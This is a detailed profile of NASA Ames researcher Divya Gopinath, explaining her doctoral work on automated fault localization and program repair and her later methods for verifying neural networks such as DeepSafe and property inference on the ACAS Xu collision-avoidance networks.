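# Divya Gopinath: from program repair at UT Austin to neural network assurance at NASA Ames

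## Her career and the two problems she has worked on

Divya Gopinath is a computer scientist who works for the contractor KBR at NASA's Ames Research Center in California. As a doctoral student she built tools that find and correct mistakes in ordinary computer programs. Since about 2017 she has worked mainly on neural networks, models that learn a task from examples instead of following hand-written rules. Engineers would like to use them in aircraft and cars, where a wrong answer can kill people, and she studies what can be proved, or at least measured, about a network's behavior. Her main tool, Prophecy, extracts rules from the inner workings of a trained network.

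### Education and posts

Gopinath has a bachelor's degree in technology and a master's in engineering. She completed her doctorate under Sarfraz Khurshid in the Department of Electrical and Computer Engineering at the University of Texas at Austin in December 2015. Her dissertation, *Systematic Techniques for More Effective Fault Localization and Program Repair* (2015), combines logical search with machine learning to locate faulty program statements and change them automatically. The National Science Foundation and the Air Force Office of Scientific Research funded the projects in it.

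She then went to Carnegie Mellon University and began working at Ames. Her published biographies are very short and give no dates for this period, so the dates here are inferred from the affiliations on her papers. *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (Gopinath, Converse and colleagues, 2019) lists her at both Carnegie Mellon University and NASA Ames. In 2021 she was an invited speaker at a workshop on formal methods for autonomous systems, where the organizers introduced her as a researcher in formal verification who both verifies neural networks and debugs programs (FMAS, 2021). NASA catalogued her talk, *Understanding and Verifying Neural Networks* (Gopinath, 2021), that November and listed her employer as Wyle, of El Segundo, California. KBR had bought Wyle in 2016, so the two names probably refer to one employer, and she probably moved from the university to the contractor between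 2019 and late 2021. More recent papers list KBR itself, including *Fighting AI with AI* (Mavridou, Gopinath and Păsăreanu, 2025), which gives all three as KBR staff at NASA Ames.

Many researchers at NASA centers are employed by companies contracted to supply scientists and engineers, and work on NASA's projects alongside its civil servants. KBR has such a contract, ISRDS-3, with the Intelligent Systems Division at Ames, which includes Gopinath's group. The company lists Ignacio López-Francos, a member of the group, among the staff on that contract. Gopinath's position looks similar, but it is not clear whether she works under the same contract. People also move between contractor and civil servant positions. Hannah Walsh, another colleague in the group, spent three summers as a contractor's intern and became a civil servant in 2021, according to NASA's *Meet System-Wide Safety's Hannah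 Walsh*.

### The group at Ames and SafeDNN

The group is called Robust Software Engineering and has close to forty members. According to NASA's *Robust Software Engineering*, it aims to make the agency's mission software more reliable and its programmers more productive, and it has projects with all of NASA's mission directorates. Most of its tools deal with conventional software. For example, Java PathFinder analyzes Java programs, and FRET turns requirements written in something close to plain English into formulas that a computer can check. NASA describes autonomy and artificial intelligence as a new target for this kind of work, which includes the project Gopinath has worked on, SafeDNN (for "safe deep neural networks").

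SafeDNN develops techniques for ensuring that systems containing neural networks are safe, robust and interpretable. The project is small. In *SafeDNN*, a set of slides from about 2021, Păsăreanu named only herself and Gopinath as members, along with "many students and collaborators". The slides list the problems that motivate the project. Tiny changes to an input can make even a highly accurate network give a wrong answer. Nobody understands well why a network gives the output it does. There is usually no specification, and the networks are too large, with too many possible inputs, to test thoroughly. The training data may also be too scarce, biased or deliberately poisoned. The project's papers up to that point covered most of these problems, with work ranging from explaining object detectors to repairing faulty networks.

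### Working with Corina Păsăreanu

Corina Păsăreanu has been Gopinath's closest collaborator throughout the neural network work. She received her doctorate from Kansas State University in 2001 and became a fellow of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional society for computer scientists, in its 2023 class. She was already a senior researcher in the Ames group in 2011, when a conference biography, ICSE's *Corina Pasareanu* (2011), credited her and her colleagues with Symbolic PathFinder. That tool performs symbolic execution, which runs a program on symbols instead of actual numbers to work out which inputs would make it take each route through the code. Like Gopinath, Păsăreanu has worked at Ames while employed elsewhere. An undated page of her research group, VeriS, describes her as a Carnegie Mellon employee who does her research at NASA.

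Gopinath and Păsăreanu's first joint paper on neural networks appears to be *DeepSafe* (Gopinath, Katz and colleagues, 2017), which is about finding regions of inputs where a network's answer stays the same. They have published together ever since, and two of their joint papers went to conferences in 2026. It is hard to tell from outside which of them is the senior partner. Gopinath is first author on *DeepSafe*, on the 2019 property inference paper and on *Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025), which presents the finished tool. Păsăreanu is a co-author on all three.

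Other researchers have joined the pair on particular projects. Guy Katz and Clark Barrett, who co-wrote *DeepSafe*, were then at Stanford University, where researchers built Reluplex and its successor Marabou, the two programs that Gopinath's methods mostly rely on for proofs. Hayes Converse of UT Austin worked with her on the 2019 paper and again in 2020 on estimating how probable a given network output is. Sanjit Seshia was a co-author in 2020 on explaining the mistakes of object detectors, and again on a 2024 survey of vision-based autonomous systems. Ravi Mangal worked on that survey and on two papers of 2025. All three publications are listed on dblp's *Divya Gopinath*, a page in a computer science bibliography. Gopinath and her colleagues, who developed Prophecy, say that Boeing, the Federal Aviation Administration and the Department of Transportation are among the organizations that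 have explored it, though "explored" may cover anything from a trial to regular use.

Computer scientists publish their main results at conferences, and Gopinath has published hers mostly in software engineering and formal methods. Her software engineering papers have appeared at the International Conference on Software Engineering (ICSE), the conference on Automated Software Engineering (ASE), and the International Symposium on Software Testing and Analysis (ISSTA). In formal methods, which uses mathematics to establish what software does, she published at Automated Technology for Verification and Analysis (ATVA) in 2018 and Computer Aided Verification (CAV) in 2021. Unusually for her, the object detector paper went to CVPR, a computer vision conference.

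Her professional service follows the same division. *Divya Gopinath*, her profile on Researchr, a site that many of these conferences share, lists her as a conference chair of the NASA Formal Methods symposium in 2024 and a member of the program committees, which choose the papers, for ISSTA in 2020 and ICSE in 2023 and 2025. She also chaired a session on machine learning at ISSTA. The most recent entries, from a second Researchr profile, are *Prophecy*, among the tool demonstrations at ICSE 2026, and *Fighting AI with AI*, at FormaliSE 2026, a smaller meeting on formal methods in software engineering.

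### Programs and networks

Gopinath has worked in two settings on the question of whether a piece of software does what it should. How hard this is to answer depends a good deal on whether anyone can read the software and whether anyone has stated what it should do.

An ordinary program consists of statements that one person wrote and another can read, and its programmer can often say exactly what counts as correct. For example, a routine that deletes a number from a list is correct if afterwards the number is gone, every other number is still there, and the stored length of the list is right. A precise requirement like this, against which one can check a program or a network, is called a specification. If the routine breaks its specification, some statement in it is at fault, and a programmer who finds that statement can usually see what it was meant to do.

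With a specification, an engineer can go beyond testing by using a solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical or numerical constraints can all hold at once. She translates the software into constraints, then adds the range of inputs of interest and the condition that the result breaks the specification. If the solver finds values that satisfy all the constraints, those values are a counterexample, an input on which the software fails. If it establishes that no such values exist, she has a proof that the software meets the specification for every input in the range. This is formal verification, and Gopinath's doctoral work and her neural network work both depend on solvers.

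A neural network consists of layers of small computing units called neurons, rather than program statements, and each layer passes its results to the next. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a simple function to the total. In a ReLU ("rectified linear unit") neuron, that function leaves a positive total unchanged and replaces any other total with zero. Researchers call the neuron "on" in the first case and "off" in the second.

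Gopinath and colleagues illustrated this in 2019 with a toy network. It takes two numbers, x₁ and x₂, passes them through two layers of two ReLU neurons each, and produces a score for each of two classes. In the first layer, one neuron computes x₁ − x₂ and the other x₁ + x₂. For the input (1, −1), the results are 2 and 0, so the first neuron is on and the second is off. In the second layer, one neuron computes 0.5 × 2 − 0.2 × 0 = 1 and is on, while the other computes −0.5 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = −1, which ReLU turns into 0. The final scores are 1 and −1, and the network chooses class 1.

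A reader can follow the arithmetic but can't tell from the weight 0.5 what the neuron is for, because no programmer chose that number for a reason. In a real network, a training procedure adjusts the weights, often millions of them, until the outputs fit a collection of examples. A wrong answer from such a network therefore can't be traced to a particular line of code.

Neural networks usually lack a specification as well. Mavridou and colleagues give the example of a requirement for a self-driving car, "Always detect pedestrians". Any engineer understands it, but the network receives only pixels, and nobody can write down which arrangements of pixels contain a pedestrian. If anyone could, there would be little need to train a network. The labeled examples stand in for the specification, but they don't cover the images in between. This also causes trouble with regulators, because under DO-178C,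 the standard for aircraft software, developers are expected to derive tests from requirements. Mavridou and colleagues point out that the standard's drafters did not have neural networks in mind.

People do agree that a network should not change its answer for no good reason. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly, often too slightly for a human eye to notice, so that a network that classified the original correctly gets the altered one wrong. There are fast methods for finding such inputs, but as Gopinath and colleagues stressed in *DeepSafe*, a search that finds none does not guarantee that none exist. No useful classifier can give the same label to every pair of inputs that lie very close together, because two inputs on either side of a boundary between labels can be arbitrarily close. A specification that requires close inputs to share a label therefore makes sense only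 inside a region where the label should be constant, and somebody has to find that region first.

Even then, the proof may be too hard to find. A solver handles the weighted sums easily because they are linear equations. The ReLU neurons make the problem hard because each one splits it into two cases, on and off. A single layer of 32 neurons has more than four billion combinations of these cases, and the solver has to rule out even the many that can never occur. Verifying even simple networks is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast on every case.

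The on/off behavior also connects the two parts of Gopinath's career. A ReLU neuron acts like an "if" statement in a program, passing the total on if it is positive and sending zero otherwise. A particular combination of on and off neurons therefore resembles one route through a program's code, which is what symbolic execution was built to analyze. Gopinath and colleagues gave this likeness as a motive for studying such combinations. They proposed to look for combinations that always lead to the same output and to treat these as specifications recovered from the network after training. However, a program's specification comes from someone who knows what the program is for, whereas a rule recovered from a network describes what that network already does. If the network has learned something wrong, the rule may describe the error, so a person still has to judge whether the behavior is acceptable.

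## Doctoral work on finding and fixing program faults, to 2016

Debugging consists of fault localization, which finds the statements that cause a failure, and program repair, which changes them so that the program works. In her dissertation, Gopinath cites an estimate that debugging takes 50% to 80% of the effort of developing and maintaining software. Researchers had mostly automated the two steps separately. She argued that one framework could automate both by combining a solver's systematic search with whatever evidence is available about the program, such as a specification, records of passing and failing tests, or rules that a learning algorithm extracts from those records. The steps would also help each other, because any input on which a repaired program still failed would go back to the localization step as new evidence.

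She concentrated on programs that query databases and programs that work on linked data structures, such as lists and trees. Linked structures are at the core of many parsers and compilers, and large companies run much of their business on database programs. Both kinds of program are hard to debug, because one wrong pointer can corrupt a tree without crashing the program, and a database program may handle thousands of rows correctly and a few wrongly. Researchers had rarely applied earlier localization and repair tools to such programs.

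### A faulty list

The dissertation opens with a routine that deletes a number from a linked list. Each node holds a number, called its key, and a pointer, `next`, to the following node. The list's `size` field stores the number of nodes. The routine walks along the list with two variables, `lst` for the current node and `prev` for the one before it. When `lst` has the key to delete, the routine should set `prev.next` to `lst.next`, so that the previous node points past the unwanted one. The faulty version sets `prev.next` to `lst`, which changes nothing because the previous node already pointed there. The routine then subtracts one from `size` as usual.

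Suppose the list is 1, 2 and the routine has to delete 2. Afterwards the list still contains 1 and 2, but its size field is 1. The specification has five requirements. Any list must have no cycles, no repeated keys, and a size field equal to its number of nodes. After a deletion, the keys must be the old ones without the deleted key, and the size must have gone down by one if the key was present. The result violates two of these requirements, because key 2 is still there and the size field no longer matches the number of nodes. A specification that required only that the size go down by one would miss the fault.

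Gopinath wrote her specifications in Alloy, a language for describing objects and the relations between them. Two existing tools, Forge and Kodkod, translate a routine and its Alloy specification into a large formula of true-or-false variables for a SAT solver, which specializes in such formulas. To look for a counterexample, she gives the solver this formula:

Pre(s) ∧ P(s, s′) ∧ ¬S(s, s′)

Here s is the state before the routine runs and s′ the state afterwards. The three parts mean that s is a valid input, that the routine leads from s to s′, and that the result breaks the specification. To keep the formula finite, the tools repeat each loop a fixed number of times and limit the number of nodes. If the solver finds no failure, there is none up to that size, but a larger input could cause one. Gopinath relied on earlier experiments in which most faults in data structure programs showed up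 on small inputs.

### Locating faults with SAT-TAR

Tarantula, a popular fault localization tool, compares the statements that failing and passing tests run. If F is the share of failing tests that run a statement and P is the share of passing tests that do, the statement's suspiciousness is F / (F + P). This works badly when passing tests also run the faulty statement. Suppose the deletion routine contains a different fault and sets `size` to 0 instead of subtracting one. A test on a list with a single node still passes, because 0 is the correct size after the deletion. Gopinath's example has two failing and two passing tests. Both failing tests and one passing test run the faulty statement, so its suspiciousness is about 0.67. Only failing tests run the pointer update, which is correct, so Tarantula gives it a suspiciousness of 1 and ranks it first, while the faulty statement ranks fourth.

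*Improving the effectiveness of spectra-based fault localization using specifications* (Gopinath, Nokhbeh Zaeem and Khurshid, 2012), an ASE conference paper, addressed this by adding a solver. Its method, SAT-TAR, takes one failing input and uses the solver to search for a run of the program on that input that satisfies the specification. The fault makes such a run impossible, so the solver returns a set of constraints that conflict only when all of them are present. SAT-TAR translates these constraints back into program statements and adds 1 to the suspiciousness of each statement. For the size fault, the statements are the faulty assignment and three others that control whether the program reaches it, but not the correct pointer update.

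SAT-TAR then generates more tests, one at a time, and prioritizes inputs whose runs cover many of the suspect statements. If such a test passes, the correct statements among the suspects become less suspicious. With two failing tests and one passing test, the faulty assignment ranks first. The method also sets aside failing tests that violate a different part of the specification, since those failures probably come from another fault.

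Gopinath tested SAT-TAR on a routine that adds a number to a binary search tree and on one that adds a branch to a tree in ANTLR, a widely used tool for building parsers. She planted nine faults and tried three of them under two specifications each, giving twelve cases. The faulty statement had an average rank of 2.5 with SAT-TAR, compared with 4.9 with Tarantula using ten random tests, 6.2 with Tarantula using tests from an earlier method designed for fault localization, and 8 with the solver alone. SAT-TAR took 7 to 8 seconds on the search tree and 16 to 96 seconds on ANTLR, nearly all of it spent extracting the conflicting constraints.

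These routines have only about 20 statements each, so moving a fault from sixth place to second or third saves a programmer little effort. The ranking should matter more in larger programs, but the solver is also slower on them. The largest test was a routine of about 100 lines from JTopas, a Java parsing library. SAT-TAR ranked both faults in it among the top two statements, taking about 18 minutes for one and four and a half for the other.

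### Repair with a solver

Gopinath's earliest repair method, which she published with Zubair Malik and Khurshid at the TACAS conference in 2011, also uses a specification. To repair a statement, she first uses the solver to search for the right values, then looks for program text that produces them. She does this instead of trying many variants of the statement because the number of variants grows quickly.

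In the list example, the method replaces the faulty statement `prev.next = lst` with `A.next = B`, where A and B are unknowns. With the list 1, 2 as input, it uses the solver to find values of A and B that make the result satisfy the specification. The solver returns the first node for A and null, meaning no node, for B. The method then looks for expressions that have these values at that point in the program. Three expressions give null: `lst.next`, `prev.next.next` and `header.next.next`. The method checks each candidate on all inputs up to a chosen size. The third works for this list but fails on longer ones. The other two pass and have the same effect.

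Gopinath planted faults in the same two kinds of routine, in 20 combinations of up to four faults each. The method repaired 19. Fifteen repairs restored the original statements, and the other four produced different but equivalent ones. Repairs to the search tree took between 1 and 34 seconds. One repair to the 45-line ANTLR routine took 71 seconds because the failure needed a larger input. The method couldn't repair the remaining case, a missing statement, because it only changes existing statements. It also doesn't replace wrong operators or constants, although it can sometimes work around a wrong operator, as when it corrected a reversed comparison by swapping the two sides.

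The quality of a repair depends heavily on the specification, because a wrong repair may pass every check if the specification is incomplete. When the specification for ANTLR required only that the new branch be in the tree, the method replaced a faulty condition with an arbitrary expression that was always true. It found the right condition only after Gopinath also required the branch to be in the right position.

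She also supplied the method's lists of suspect statements by hand instead of taking them from SAT-TAR. The experiments therefore tested localization and repair separately, and the claim that they work as one process rests mostly on the design. The plan of locating suspect parts and solving for new values was still useful later in NNrepair, a tool for neural networks. Other researchers also continued to use specifications and solvers. For example, Zemín, Gutiérrez Brida and colleagues (2019), in *Stryker*, used a SAT solver to rule out infeasible variants of a faulty program.

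### Repairing database programs

*Data-guided repair of selection statements* (2014), presented at ICSE, describes a method for correcting the conditions that select rows from a table in programs written in ABAP, the language of SAP's business software. IBM practitioners estimated that about a quarter of the defects in ABAP code involve selection. The method needs only the correct output for the data on which the program failed, and not a specification as detailed as those for the list, which few programmers write. Gopinath developed it with Khurshid and with Diptikalyan Saha and Satish Chandra of IBM Research India.

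Gopinath gives the example of a program that adds up customers' orders after deleting those from 2009 or earlier with a price above 5. The totals for customers 1 and 3 are correct, but customer 2's total is 25 instead of 32. That customer has four orders, with prices of 7, 13, 15 and 10, and the program keeps only the last two. The repair has three steps:

1. The method trusts the program's decisions for customers 1 and 3, and uses their rows as examples to predict which of customer 2's rows it should keep. It makes the prediction with a support vector machine, an algorithm that treats each row as a point and looks for the boundary that best separates the two groups. The algorithm also rates its confidence in each prediction. Here it keeps 13, 15 and 10, which add up to 38.
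2. Since 38 is wrong, a solver reconsiders the least confident predictions. It leaves 15 and 10 alone, and finds that keeping 7 and deleting 13 gives 32.
3. A decision tree, which classifies rows by a series of simple tests, learns a short condition that fits all the corrected decisions. It keeps orders from after 2008 or with a price of at most 8.

The change of year is unnecessary, but the new price limit corrects the fault. Gopinath preferred short conditions because they are less likely to fit only the rows at hand. She used decision trees again a few years later to learn rules from neuron activations.

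The tests used seven faults from industrial programs, with real data of up to about 92,000 rows. Six of the seven suggestions were useful, meaning close to a programmer's correction. Finding the right decisions took one to eight minutes, and learning the condition took up to 25 minutes. Gopinath estimated that trying every variant with one clause added, removed or replaced could take up to 200 hours. The predictions were right for between none and all of the affected rows. In the case where they were all wrong, only two rows were affected, and the solver corrected both.

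The suggestions were hints and usually not finished repairs. In one case the correct condition required a value above 0, but the method suggested above 6 because no row in the data showed the difference. The only failure was on a program that could select wrong rows and still produce correct output, because a later statement deleted them. The method learned from these selections as if they were correct. Part of the work was also manual, including translating the ABAP code into a form the solver could use.

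These are still the strongest results in the dissertation, because the faults and the data were real. To test the other methods, Gopinath planted nearly all the faults herself.

### Repairing conditions in ordinary programs

The last method applies the same idea to the conditions of "if" and "while" statements in Java programs, and needs only a set of tests as evidence. It appears in the dissertation and in a short ICSME conference paper, *Repairing intricate faults in code using machine learning and path exploration*, where Gopinath, Wang and colleagues (2016) call it MLR.

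Their example is a routine that checks for faulty loops in a list whose nodes point both forward and back. Its condition detects only nodes that point to themselves, so it misses longer loops. Each time a test reaches the condition, MLR records the program's state and whether the condition was true. A support vector machine learns from the passing tests and predicts what the condition should have been each time a failing test reached it. MLR then reruns the failing tests and forces the condition to match the predictions.

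This is harder than with database rows, because a program may reach the same condition many times in one test, and each outcome can affect what happens next. So if a test still fails, MLR uses Java PathFinder to try both outcomes wherever the predictions were least certain. Once all the tests pass, a decision tree learns the new condition. In the example, the new condition reports a loop wherever the next node doesn't point back to the current one. This check is correct for the lists in question and quite different from the original condition.

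In the dissertation, Gopinath planted eight faults in routines for lists and trees. All eight repairs passed the tests, but only seven were correct in general. The eighth was wrong because no test distinguished its condition from the right one. For that repair, the passing tests supplied only 18.5% of the recorded states, the lowest share of the eight, and the predictions cut Java PathFinder's search by just 3.6%. With better tests, the predictions often cut the search by over 80%. She gives no running times for these repairs.

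Gopinath and colleagues compared MLR with two general repair tools on six faults. GenProg searches for patches by a process modeled on evolution, and SPR fills in templates. MLR repaired five faults correctly, and its patch for the sixth passed the tests but was wrong. When given the location of the fault, GenProg repaired none and SPR repaired one. When allowed to change any part of the program, GenProg found patches for three faults and SPR for four, but only one of SPR's was correct. One of the wrong patches skipped the faulty loop. The comparison favors MLR, since its developers chose the programs and planted the kind of fault it repairs. MLR also needs the location of the fault, and the test programs were small.

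A Fujitsu patent granted in December 2017, *Machine learning based software program repair* (Gopinath, Prasad and Yoshida, 2017), uses machine learning at a different stage of repair, to estimate how effective a possible change to a program would be. The Divya Gopinath listed as an inventor is probably the same person, given the patent's subject.

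## First proofs about neural networks, 2017 to 2019

Gopinath's first two methods for neural networks were DeepSafe (2017) and property inference (2019). DeepSafe looks for regions of inputs where the network's answer stays the same, while property inference looks for combinations of on and off neurons that guarantee an output. Neither requires anyone to write a specification. Both use labeled inputs to guess a property and then a solver to check it.

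The solver was Reluplex, which Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and three other researchers introduced in 2017. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints, to networks of ReLU neurons. It calculates upper and lower limits for each neuron's total to avoid splitting every neuron into an on case and an off case. If the total is positive for every input in the region, the neuron is always on and needs no splitting. Small regions are easier to verify because more neurons stay on, or stay off, throughout.

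A network is locally robust at an input if every other input within some distance δ gets the same label. *Reluplex* (2017) checked this on one network for five arbitrary points and five values of δ. Such results apply only near the chosen points, and someone has to pick a suitable δ for each. The paper also described global robustness, which covers all inputs at once but is harder to prove, because the solver has to compare two copies of the network and can't confine its search to a small region. DeepSafe is a compromise between local and global robustness.

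### Finding safe regions with DeepSafe

Gopinath and colleagues used labeled data to decide where the regions should be and how large to make them. The method has three steps:

1. It groups the inputs with k-means, an algorithm that assigns each point to the nearest of several centers, moves each center to the average of its points, and repeats. If a group contains inputs with different labels, the method splits it again, until every group has a single label.
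2. It draws a region around the center of each cluster. The radius r is the average distance from the center to the cluster's inputs, and not the largest, because other labels are more likely near the edge. Clusters with many inputs for their radius come first, and the method ignores sparse ones.
3. It uses Reluplex to look for a point in the region where a wrong label scores at least as high as the cluster's own label.

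If c is the center, l the cluster's label and l′ a wrong label, the solver looks for an input x such that:

‖x − c‖ ≤ r and score(x, l′) ≥ score(x, l)

If no such x exists, the network can't mistake anything in the region for l′. Gopinath and colleagues called this targeted robustness. A region is completely safe if the network has targeted robustness there against every wrong label. Proving it for only some labels is still useful when one mistake is much worse than the others, such as a sharp right turn where an aircraft should turn left. The method starts with the wrong label that scores highest at the center, because that label is the most likely to have a counterexample, and Reluplex usually finds a counterexample faster than it can prove that none exists.

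For some data the method forms clusters by straight-line distance, which Reluplex can't express, so the solver uses Manhattan distance, the sum of the differences in each coordinate. Manhattan distance is never smaller than straight-line distance, so every point within a Manhattan distance of r lies inside the original region. (The 2017 text prints this inequality backwards, but the containment it relies on is correct.) Any counterexample is therefore in the cluster, but a proof of safety covers only part of it. With five inputs, as in the aircraft system below, that part is about 5% of the region's volume.

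### Results on aircraft advisories and handwritten digits

The Federal Aviation Administration was developing ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system uses the distance and direction to another aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading, and both aircraft's speeds to choose one of five advisories: "clear of conflict", meaning no turn is necessary, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. It was originally a lookup table, which takes up 2 gigabytes even in reduced form. An experimental version replaces the table with 45 small neural networks, one for each combination of the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation. Each network has five inputs and 300 ReLU neurons in six layers.

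For one of these networks, about 2.7 million labeled inputs formed 7,100 clusters with more than one member. Gopinath and colleagues ran Reluplex on the 40 densest, with a limit of 12 hours each. It proved 18 of them completely safe. For nine others, it proved targeted robustness against some labels and timed out on the rest, and for three it timed out on every label. Six clusters contained adversarial examples. It is unclear what happened with the remaining four.

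The network's developers did not regard every adversarial example as a mistake. They suggested searching only among inputs with the same intruder heading and the same two speeds as nearby inputs that the network classified correctly. With this restriction, four of the six clusters still had adversarial examples, including some where the network advised a strong left turn instead of a strong right. Experts on the system agreed these were genuine errors but considered them borderline and of little importance.

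The second test used MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images of 784 pixels each. None of the ten densest clusters was completely safe. In eight of them, Reluplex found adversarial examples for every wrong digit, and in the two densest it found them for all but the wrong digit with the lowest score at the cluster's center. This was not surprising, because networks trained on MNIST were already known to be easy to fool.

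DeepSafe's guarantees depend on the assumption that every input in a region should have the same label. Gopinath and colleagues acknowledged that this can be false if the training data are unrepresentative. If some inputs in a region should have a different label but none of them are in the data, the network may wrongly give them the cluster's label, and the solver would then prove the region "safe". An apparent adversarial example may also be an input whose true label differs from the cluster's, so people still had to examine the examples.

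### Rules about neurons

Distance between raw inputs is also a poor guide to whether two images show the same thing, since two people's handwritten sevens may differ in hundreds of pixels. Property inference instead groups inputs by how the network processes them. Gopinath and colleagues based the method on the similarity between neuron combinations and program paths.

An activation pattern says which of some chosen neurons are on and which are off, and leaves the others free. The aim is to find a pattern that guarantees something about the output:

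for all X, σ(X) ⇒ P(F(X))

Here X is an input, σ(X) means X satisfies the pattern, F(X) is the network's output, and P is the property the output should have, such as class 1 getting the highest score.

For example, in the 2019 paper's toy network, the input (1, −1) turns on the first-layer neuron that computes x₁ − x₂ and leaves off the one that computes x₁ + x₂, and the network chooses class 1. Whenever this pattern holds, x₁ − x₂ is positive and the second neuron contributes nothing, so the scores are 0.5(x₁ − x₂) for class 1 and −0.5(x₁ − x₂) for class 2. Class 1 therefore always has the higher score, and the rule derived from this one input covers infinitely many others.

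There is no such guarantee when both neurons are on. Both are on for (1, 0) and (4, 3), but the network puts these inputs in different classes because their scores are (0.3, −0.3) and (−0.2, 0.2), respectively.

The rule about the first layer is an input property, which means it covers a set of neurons and all the earlier neurons that feed into them. Each condition then becomes a linear inequality on the inputs, here x₁ − x₂ > 0 and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, and together they define a convex region, one without holes or dents. The region is therefore easy to describe, but it is often tiny.

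A layer property sets conditions on only one layer, regardless of which neurons were on in earlier layers. The toy network also predicts class 1 whenever the second layer's first neuron is on and its second neuron is off. This rule covers both (1, −1) and (1, 0), although they produce different patterns in the first layer. A layer property can therefore cover many separate regions of inputs. On a small MNIST network with ten layers of ten neurons, half of the paper's 22 input properties covered fewer than 20 images each, while each of the eight layer properties covered more than 3,000.

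### Extracting and proving the rules

There are far too many possible patterns to check them all, so Gopinath and colleagues used two shortcuts.

To find an input property, the method starts with one input and records the status of every neuron. It then removes these conditions greedily, one whole layer at a time starting from the last, and uses Reluplex to check whether the rule still holds. When the rule fails, the method restores the layer it just dropped and tries removing the conditions on that layer's neurons one by one. In the toy network, the second layer's conditions are unnecessary, but both conditions in the first layer are needed. The number of solver calls is at most the number of layers plus the number of neurons in the widest layer, which is manageable, though each call can be slow.

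To find layer properties, the method first records which neurons in a layer are on or off for many inputs. It then trains a decision tree to predict the output from these records, much as Gopinath had done with database rows. Each path through the tree is a candidate rule. The method discards any rule that an input in the data contradicts, then uses the Reluplex solver to try to prove the rest in descending order of support, the number of inputs that match the rule's on/off pattern. If Reluplex finds a counterexample, the method adds conditions on more neurons in the layer and tries again, if necessary until the pattern covers the whole layer.

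Learning the trees took about 45 seconds per layer on an ACAS Xu network with 384,221 labeled inputs. One rule for "clear of conflict" at the fifth layer covered about 109,000 inputs, and Reluplex proved a strengthened version of it within five minutes. Reluplex also proved 3,600 related input properties in about a minute each.

People could understand some of the rules. Under one rule, the advisory is "clear of conflict", whatever the two speeds, when the intruder is 48,608 feet away, directly behind, and flying in nearly the opposite direction, which makes sense because the aircraft are moving apart. Experts confirmed that the rule was valid and said they had not known the network behaved this way.

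The rules for turns were much weaker, and none covered more than 2,138 inputs. The only proofs the paper describes in detail are for "clear of conflict", which was probably the easiest advisory. According to Păsăreanu, the group later estimated how likely ACAS Xu was to change its answer and found that "clear of conflict" decisions were highly robust, while three of the four turn advisories were more vulnerable.

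In the MNIST tests, the network misclassified an image of a 1 as a 2. Gopinath and colleagues extracted the pattern for that image and calculated a range for each pixel within which the pattern would still hold. The network makes the same mistake on any image within those ranges. Developers can use such images to investigate the cause or retrain the network.

### Skipping part of the network

Gopinath and colleagues also used layer properties to make a network faster, a technique they called distillation. If an input satisfies a rule at an early layer, the program returns the rule's answer and skips the remaining layers. Otherwise it runs them as usual.

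They tried this on an eight-layer MNIST network that was too complex for Reluplex. They tested the rules on 5,000 images instead of proving them, and kept the rules that were right at least 98% of the time. Applying these rules after the first pooling layer, which condenses the image features from earlier layers, cut the running time by 22%. Accuracy fell from 0.9943 to 0.9903, which means 97 errors in 10,000 images instead of 57, an increase of about 70%. This would be a poor trade for a safety-critical system, and the paper presents the experiment as preliminary.

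### Splitting hard proofs

A layer property can also divide a difficult proof into two easier ones. Suppose an engineer wants to prove that every input in region A leads to output B. She can instead prove that every input in A satisfies a pattern σ at some layer, and that σ always leads to B. Each proof involves only part of the network, and she can reuse the second proof for other regions.

Gopinath and colleagues tried this on three ACAS Xu requirements. In each of the following situations, the advisory should be "clear of conflict":

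| Situation | Direct proof | Split proof |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder at least 36,000 feet away, to one side or behind, flying fast in the opposite direction | 31 minutes | 7 minutes in total |
| Intruder at least 12,000 feet away, on either side or behind, flying in the opposite direction at any speed | No result after 12 hours | Longest parallel job: 2 hours 10 minutes |
| Very slow intruder at least 55,948 feet away in any direction, with the drone flying fast | 5 hours | Longest parallel job: 1 hour 30 minutes |

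The 7-minute result is the clearest. The fifth-layer pattern covered all 195 known inputs in the region, so the proof could be split in two, although the pattern needed conditions on 48 of the layer's 50 neurons. Proving that the pattern guarantees the advisory took five minutes, and proving that every input in the region satisfies the pattern took two.

The pattern covered only 5,276 of 7,618 known inputs in the 12,000-foot case and 256 of 441 in the slow-intruder case. Gopinath and colleagues had to divide these regions into many pieces and check them in parallel. The times in the table are for the slowest piece, so they are not comparable with the time for the direct proof, which was a single job. All the pieces together may have used more computing time. The server had eight cores, so if more than eight jobs ran at once, some would have had to share or wait. Some of the gain may also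 come from dividing the region, which is possible without learned patterns. Still, the method settled a requirement that Reluplex had failed to settle in 12 hours.

The original conference paper defined the three requirements incorrectly, and Gopinath and colleagues later published a corrected version. The table follows the corrected definitions.

### Solvers since Reluplex

These running times are now mainly of historical interest, because solvers have improved a great deal. Researchers compare solvers in an annual competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that α,β-CROWN won in 2025, followed by NeuralSAT and PyRAT.

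The best tools have converged on one approach, which they run on graphics processors. They calculate linear upper and lower bounds on each neuron's output, layer by layer, for the whole region of inputs. If the bounds on the final scores are tight enough, the proof is finished. If not, the tool splits the problem, for example into one case where a certain neuron is on and one where it is off, and calculates tighter bounds for each.

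ACAS Xu is still one of the competition's benchmarks. The benchmark uses the ten requirements from the original Reluplex work, which Gopinath and colleagues also drew on for their split proofs. Applying the requirements to the 45 networks gives 186 problems. Some of these originally took days, and some never finished. In 2025 the limit was 116 seconds per problem, too short for even the 7-minute split proof.

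The benchmarks now include much larger networks. ACAS Xu networks have about 13,000 parameters (the weights and constants set in training), while the largest network in the competition, an image classifier, has 138 million. But fewer than half of the teams voted to include it in the main track, and Kaulen and colleagues still describe verifying neural networks as an open problem.

The solvers can also be wrong. Under the competition's stricter test for counterexamples, NeuralSAT gave five answers that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, and α,β-CROWN gave none. The organizers also found that, because of rounding, a counterexample could violate a requirement on one computer and satisfy it on another. They want solvers to eventually supply a proof whenever they report that no counterexample exists.

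## Aircraft cameras, outside tests and vision-language models, 2020 to 2026

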